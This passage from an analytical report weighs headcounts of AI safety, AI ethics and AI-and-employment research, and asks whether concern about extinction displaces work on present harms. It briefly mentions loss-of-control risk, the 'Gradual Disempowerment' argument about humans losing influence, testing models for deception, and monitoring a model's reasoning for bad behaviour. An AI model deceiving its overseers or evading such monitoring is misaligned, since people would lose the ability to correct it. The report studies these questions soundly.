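RePEc also classifies authors, and puts 129 of its 74,391 registered authors under AI. Most need at least five papers on the AI list, but someone whose first paper is less than ten years old can qualify if a quarter of their listed papers are on it. The 129 include people who study AI in banking or competition, but not anyone who hasn't registered. A separate RePEc page, *Authors in Artificial Intelligence*, has only 75 names and is clearly incomplete, since it leaves out Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who ranks first among the 129.

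Few of these economists work only on AI. RePEc lists two AI authors in MIT's economics department, with a combined weight of 0.06. It weights authors by the share of all their listed papers that concern AI, and divides that weight among their employers if they have several. Someone who studied wages for 30 years and now works full-time on AI would still have a low weight, so the figure doesn't measure how much time people currently spend on AI.

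A rough estimate has to start from the number of papers. If 250 papers have three authors each, they list 750 names, belonging to perhaps 500 different people. If each paper takes six months to a year of full-time work, as in the earlier estimate for AI ethics, the total is 125 to 250 FTEs. But economists often spend years on a paper that uses confidential records, and at two years per paper the total would be 500 FTEs.

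This leaves out research assistants, as well as staff at statistical agencies, unions and AI companies whose work never becomes a working paper. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found evidence of research assistants in about 40% of the 2025 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Adding up the staff of research centres would bring back double counting. Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, works at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and co-leads an NBER project on measuring AI's economic effects.

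| Measure | Number | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers on labour and data work, 2020–2025 | 58 | Includes the working conditions of data labellers |
| RePEc working papers on AI, 2025 | 617 | Includes all economics of AI |
| Those about work | About 250 | Based on five titles |
| Those about job losses | About 120 | Based on the same five titles |
| Abstracts on AI, automation and work since 2020 | About 21,000 | Includes robots and several other disciplines |
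| Authors whom RePEc classifies under AI | 129 | Covers all economics of AI, but only registered authors |
| Research time behind papers on AI and work, 2025 | 125–500 FTEs | Assumes how long a paper takes |

In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers and about 485 fairness papers at the ten conferences, and perhaps 250 working papers on AI and jobs. That would be 64% for safety, 24% for bias and 12% for jobs. The jobs share is by far the least certain, and could be anything from 2% to 23% because the sample of titles was small. The comparison also mixes peer-reviewed conference papers with working papers that may not have been peer reviewed.

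### How economists look for job losses

In much of the research, economists first ask which jobs AI could affect. They break an occupation into tasks and call a task "exposed" if AI could, for example, halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Michael Webb, who held one of the 2015 grants on jobs, made an early measure of exposure by matching the wording of AI patents to descriptions of tasks. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania later used GPT-4 to classify tasks.

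Mouchel and colleagues show how much such a measure depends on one choice. They give a task a score of 1 if a general-purpose AI system could speed it up enough, and 0 if AI could not. If the task would need extra software, access to company data or the ability to interpret images, it gets δ, a number between 0 and 1. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them:

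exposure = (share of time on tasks scored 1) + δ × (share of time on tasks scored δ)

Suppose an accountant spends 20% of her time on tasks that AI could speed up now, 50% on tasks that would need extra software, and 30% on tasks AI can't help with. Her exposure is 0.20 if δ is 0, 0.45 if δ is a half and 0.70 if δ is 1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the value of δ, because it is the credit given to software that does not exist yet. Their index calibrated to actual use of AI gives a lower count of exposed workers than the GPT-4 measure when δ is a half, the usual value, but a higher count when δ is 0.

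Exposure alone doesn't show that anyone has lost a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for actual losses in payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, an American company that processes wages for millions of workers. It compares employment in more and less exposed occupations for workers of different ages. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

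The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed jobs, so it is not the size of a fall in employment. If the number of young people in less exposed jobs had risen from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that the number in exposed jobs had fallen from 100 to about 89, and some of the gap would come from growth in less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the gap has widened since their first version of August 2025.

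The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expensive borrowing could have reduced hiring at firms that employ many young programmers. But the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a 16% relative decline after controlling for shocks to each firm, and similar results when technology companies are left out. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation, though higher rates could still lead a firm to cut programmers before receptionists. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

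Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. They found that as firms adopted AI, demand for workers fell in occupations where AI could do more of the tasks on average, but it fell less when the work AI could do was concentrated in a few tasks. If AI takes over two of a clerk's ten tasks, for example, she can spend more time on the other eight. She can't shift her time this way if AI does a fifth of every task, because none of her tasks is unaffected.

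Firms that adopted AI also became more productive and needed more workers, which offset most of the losses and made the overall effect on employment modest. To test whether AI caused these effects, Hampole and colleagues used data on which universities each firm had traditionally hired from. Those links affected how easily a firm could recruit people with AI skills, but existed before the changes in demand.

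The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found large job losses across the whole economy. Hampole and colleagues' data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI that predates ChatGPT. A firm could also lose entry-level jobs without its total employment falling if it hired older workers instead. The ADP study is better evidence about young workers since 2022, while Hampole and colleagues say more about why total employment might hold up.

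Other economists work entirely with theory. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, modelled a labour market in which people take time to find jobs. In their model, AI causes no unemployment if it keeps improving without limit, and a subsidy for jobs that AI might replace raises welfare by 26.6% in the short run. They warn that AI's effects in such a market are very uncertain, so these results are more useful for understanding how job losses might happen than for predicting them.

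### Job losses in safety reports

The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes labour market effects among its systemic risks. Its contributors include Acemoglu and Sam Manning, who worked on the GPT-4 measure of exposure. A government official who uses the report to define AI safety would therefore have good reason to include labour economists in the field.

AI companies' published safety frameworks leave job losses outside AI safety, since a company can meet its commitments while its products put thousands of people out of work. Yet the same companies pay for research on jobs. Anthropic publishes data on which work tasks people use its chatbot for, and economists use the data to measure how exposed jobs are to AI. The researchers who do this work are unlikely to appear in a count of safety staff.

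Most headcounts follow the companies' narrower practice. Adding 125 to 500 FTEs of research on AI and work to McAleese's 1,100 would increase his total by about 11% to 45%. Including this research would make sense in a count of everyone trying to prevent serious harm from AI, but many economists who study AI and work have other aims, such as finding out whether AI raises wages or productivity.

### From losing work to losing influence

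The best argument for treating job losses as an advanced-AI risk comes from "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans a takeover.

Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to take some account of ordinary people. People can put pressure on them by striking, quitting, emigrating or refusing to obey. If AI did nearly all the work, companies could manage without employees and governments could live on taxes from a few AI businesses, so both would have less reason to listen to everyone else.

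Each step could seem sensible to the people who took it. A firm that kept its human accountants would lose business to cheaper rivals, and a government that refused to use AI officials might fall behind its neighbours. AI businesses could then turn their economic power into political power, for instance by lobbying against the taxes that support the unemployed. People might not notice the problem until they could no longer reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider it an existential risk, even though it might not kill anyone.

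Critics can point out that pensioners have a great deal of political influence without working, because they vote and own property, so influence does not depend only on a person's own job. But pensioners live among millions of taxpayers whom the government still needs, which makes them weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. States that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Some of them neglect their citizens, but Norway is a rich democracy, so institutions matter too.

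The argument also requires AI to replace almost everyone, and the evidence so far shows far less than that. A 19% gap among young workers in exposed jobs might be an early sign of much wider replacement, or replacement might go no further. Payroll studies can help show how much firms still need people, but not whether people would lose political power if firms stopped needing them.

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) list nine challenges, including growth, income distribution, decision-making power and safety risks. All three are among the top eight authors in RePEc's AI ranking, so the overlap with AI safety extends to leading economists. An economist working on decision-making power under this agenda could reasonably count as an AI safety researcher even in the narrow sense.

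### The case for separate counts

Most research on AI and jobs is still better counted separately from AI safety. Labour economists use payroll records and surveys, publish in their own journals, and advise on matters such as training, taxes and unemployment benefits. Someone who can test a model for deception has no particular skill in any of this. An economic shock that leaves institutions intact is also easier to recover from than an engineered pandemic, because a government can raise benefits next year if this year's are too low.

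Separate totals also help people who use headcounts to judge how neglected work on loss of control is, since adding 500 economists who study wages would make that work look less neglected than it is. But leaving out all research on employment would also exclude the few people who study how job losses could lead to a permanent loss of human influence. They should count towards the total for advanced-AI risk, whatever their discipline.

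A count based on employers can't make that distinction. According to Equitable Growth, Manning and Tomas Aguirre studied which workers in exposed jobs could cope best with losing them, for example because they had savings. Aguirre works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is on McAleese's list. He may therefore be one of the 1,100 people counted as working on AI safety, although their study is about ordinary unemployment.

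## Has work on advanced-AI risk grown at the expense of work on present harms?

Work on advanced-AI risk has probably not, for the most part, grown at the expense of work on present harms. Research on present harms has kept growing, though much more slowly than research on advanced-AI risk, and warnings about extinction do not seem to make the public care less about bias. The best evidence to the contrary comes from policy, where British and European officials have given bias less prominence than weapons, hacking and loss of control. There is little evidence on funding.

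### The distraction argument

Many critics of AI safety argue that concern about extinction takes talent, money and political attention away from people AI already harms. *Nature*'s editors took this view in June 2023, calling for "serious discussion about actual risks" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Later that year Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which people who face discrimination now have to wait while others deal with dangers that may never arrive.

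Silva and Oduro support the argument with remarks by prominent people. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias. These remarks show how the two scientists rank the risks, but not that anyone moved money or staff as a result.

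One reply is that the total attention people give to AI can grow. Someone who reads about rogue AI may start to wonder about software used in hiring too, and the time she spends on both may come from subjects unrelated to AI.

Another reply is that the two kinds of work can share methods and regulation. A law that gave outside auditors access to AI models would help those looking for racial bias and those looking for deception. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would require a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat groups fairly. But the two communities' methods don't overlap much at present. Silva and Oduro found that 38% of safety papers examine the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers. About 10% of ethics papers study people and 5% audit a system, compared with 1% and 0.4% of safety papers.

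Much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. Moving some researchers from bias to extinction risk could be right if AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, even if research on bias suffers, but even a small transfer is a waste if that chance is negligible. Evidence about displacement can therefore show whether a transfer has happened, but not whether it would be a mistake.

### What would count as displacement

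The distraction argument is that growth in work on advanced AI has made work on present harms smaller than it would otherwise have been. A falling share is not enough to show this. If safety grows from 10 researchers to 100 while ethics grows from 50 to 80, the ethics share falls from 83% to 44%, even though ethics has gained 30 people. To show displacement, a critic would need evidence that ethics would have grown to more than 80 without the growth in safety.

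| | Unequal growth | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Both sides publish more, but safety grows faster | Researchers leave bias for safety and nobody replaces them |
| Money | Safety funders bring in new money | A funder cuts grants on present harms to pay for safety |
| Public attention | People worry more about extinction and as much as before about bias | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias |
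| Policy | New bodies deal with advanced AI while others still deal with bias | Officials drop bias to make room for advanced AI |

### Research papers

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Papers focused on race, where critics might expect to see a decline first, rose from 17 to 69.

Silva and Oduro report that ethics "fell to 4.2%" of papers at the seven mainstream conferences in 2025. Any fall was almost certainly from a peak between 2020 and 2025, not from the 2020 level. The two ethics conferences held in 2020 accepted 138 papers. If about 85% of those counted as ethics, which was the average at ethics conferences over the six years, then about 200 of the 318 ethics papers in 2020 appeared at mainstream conferences, or 3% of the papers there.

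Safety research also did not push ethics research out of the mainstream conferences. The share of ethics papers that appeared at specialist ethics conferences, rather than mainstream ones, fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. The ten conferences accepted about 13,200 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and safety papers made up about 1,250 of that increase. If ethics researchers were competing for places, they lost far more to other AI research than to safety.

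Following individual researchers to see whether people who published on fairness in 2020 later switched to safety would be more informative. Roytburg and Miller's collection has the names and dates needed to do this, but they used it to study who works with whom. Even that test would miss a doctoral student who chose to study jailbreaks rather than fairness at the start of her career, because she never switched. Staff changes at AI companies don't settle the question either, since companies have closed teams of both kinds.

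### Money

Julian Hazell estimates that grant-makers give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over how many years. Spread over five years, that would be about $40 million a year. Safety therefore probably receives more philanthropic money, though neither figure covers university salaries, government research grants or spending by companies.

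The gap alone doesn't show that work on advanced-AI risk took money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, also funds work on global health and farm animals. If it stopped funding AI safety, the money would probably go to those causes rather than to research on hiring algorithms.

A better test is what happened to organisations that work on present harms after warnings about extinction were widely reported in spring 2023. The table shows new grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three such organisations, each divided by the number of years it covers.

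| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | None | $250,000 |
| MacArthur, Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | None |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| Total | $1,047,000 | $1,418,000 |

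The total rose by 35%, whereas displacement would be expected to reduce it. But the table covers only a few grants to well-known groups, and it leaves out a $300,000 grant that Ford made to AI for the People in 2021 for an unstated period. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so they may have chosen some of the 2023 grants before the warnings. A sudden collapse in funding looks unlikely from these figures, but a slower shift after 2023, when safety research grew fastest, is still possible.

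### Public attention

The most direct test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

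They assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

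The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

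One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. The earlier drop was therefore probably due to chance, or at least too small to detect reliably.

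These are good experiments, but they test a mild version of the argument. Reading five headlines is very different from following the news for several years. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a foundation has to divide a fixed budget. Hoes made a modest claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

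Other evidence suggests that extinction risk draws fairly little public concern away from other AI harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern more. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after spring 2023, but so did general interest in AI.

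### Policy

Officials can neglect bias even if the public still cares about it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

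This is only partial evidence of displacement. The minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had little work on bias to drop. It was also setting up a new team to work on fraud and AI-made images of child abuse, which are present harms. The government gave national security and crime as its reasons, so fear of extinction was at most one influence on the decision.

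The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a case of present harms being displaced. The code explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its third draft moved discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to an optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, blamed a narrow reading of the act in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that the act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

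According to Tech Policy Press, a website about technology policy, that draft kept four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters seem to have thought that risks to human rights did not come mainly from the "high-impact capabilities" of powerful models. This reasoning favours advanced-AI risks, but it does not show that the drafters had to remove discrimination from the compulsory list to make room for them.

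The final code was a compromise. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it still leaves fundamental rights off the list of specified risks, but requires developers to identify other systemic risks their models could pose, considering factors such as social impact. Developers might therefore still have to assess the risk of discrimination. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring do not depend on the code.

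Earlier policy was mixed too. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, privacy and job losses, despite months of publicity about extinction, and Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". The following month Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing domestic and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and job losses, which is reasonable only if those bodies do handle them.

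International reports have a similar problem of scope. Roytburg and Miller criticize them for focusing heavily on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias. The criticism is a little unfair to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, which had a section on bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. That scope could include bias in a leading chatbot but would exclude bias in a bank's older credit-scoring software.

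Officials could also lose interest in bias for reasons other than safety. Silva and Oduro note that research and policy associated with diversity, equity and inclusion are under political attack. A government that stopped working on bias for that reason might have done so even if nobody had worried about extinction.

### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure is that 83.1% of co-author links join people in the same category, a measure called homophily. For example, in a hypothetical group of five researchers, Ana and Ben publish only on safety, Carla and Dev only on ethics, and Eve on both. Ana has written a paper with Ben, Carla has written one with Dev, and Ben has written one with Carla. Eve has written one with Ana and another with Dev.

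Eve belongs to neither of the pure categories, so the measure leaves out her two links. Two of the other three links, Ana–Ben and Carla–Dev, join people in the same category, so homophily is 67%. If Eve's links counted as links between different categories, it would be two of five, or 40%.

Homophily is lower when calculated for each community separately. Two links involve a safety researcher, Ana–Ben and Ben–Carla, and only Ana–Ben stays within safety, so homophily for safety is 50%. It is also 50% for ethics. The overall figure is higher because it includes the Ben–Carla link only once, while the separate figures include it once for each community.

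The same calculation with Roytburg and Miller's own figures shows that they left out the mixed authors' links. They found homophily of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, these percentages imply 36 links between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and 77 between two ethics researchers. The overall figure is then:

(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

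This matches their result exactly, leaving no room for links that involve a mixed author. About half of the authors in the network were mixed, so the 83.1% describes collaboration only among the other half. It is still well above the roughly 51% that random pairing of safety and ethics authors would give, though labelling people by the keywords in their joint papers pushes it up. The divide is real but narrower than the claim that four in five of all collaborations stay within one community suggests.

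Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors rather than papers, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration is normal for such a network. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily to 90.7%, which suggests that those authors do help connect the two sides.

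Few established fairness researchers seem to collaborate closely with safety researchers, which makes them less likely to be recruited into safety work. But the two communities can still compete for new students and for the same officials' time.

### Problems they share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for topics that ethics and safety papers share. One of them relabelled all 3,550 papers in their study, applying both the ethics and the safety lists of risks to each. A fairness paper could then get a safety label if it dealt with a safety problem, and vice versa.

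They found seven kinds of risk that both safety and ethics researchers study: systems that nobody can explain, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of training data, changes in the data a system receives after release, and malicious use. The two fields often study these risks for different reasons. When the data change, for example, a safety researcher might ask whether the system still works, while an ethics researcher might ask whether it has become less fair to some groups.

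Ethics and safety researchers also propose some of the same solutions. Both groups try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, and both study how to resist attacks. Both also use autoencoders, a type of neural network that can reveal patterns in how another network represents information. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in those representations and safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can understand, so better autoencoders could help both groups.

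In other areas, the two groups had little work in common. Safety researchers almost never involved affected people in designing a system, and they rarely studied how to reduce bias. Ethics researchers had not taken up safety researchers' practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope that joint work on the shared problems will reduce what they see as a competition for funding and public attention. They acknowledge setting aside cases where the two sides' goals might be incompatible. Their results show that cooperation is possible on many technical problems, but would not help a funder decide whether to give its last grant to a study of biased medical software or a test for biological weapons.

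### Krueger's objection to the counts

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, has objected to how headcounts separate the communities. He was commenting on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, which counted only people working "directly" on existential risk and left out AI ethics work that might help indirectly.

Krueger thought this way of counting could encourage an "us-vs-them" attitude. In his view, it also assumes that the people it includes know which work reduces existential risk, when there is little agreement about that, and some of the agreement may exist only because the community is insular. It leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it counts. And it may put off AI researchers who are becoming concerned about existential risk on their own, by implying that they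 don't count. He wanted the field to work out which research is especially useful against existential risk, and to seek agreement on this outside its own community.

His point about identical work is the strongest. Suppose two researchers use the same method to find hidden patterns in a language model, one to detect racial bias and the other to detect deception. A strict headcount includes only the second, even if each could use the other's results. Leaving out the first makes sense when counting people who are trying to prevent a catastrophe, but it undercounts useful research.

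The same problem affects any attempt to measure displacement. If the first researcher starts calling her work AI safety because grants are easier to get under that name, the counts will show one more safety researcher and one fewer ethics researcher, even though she may still be running the same experiments on bias.
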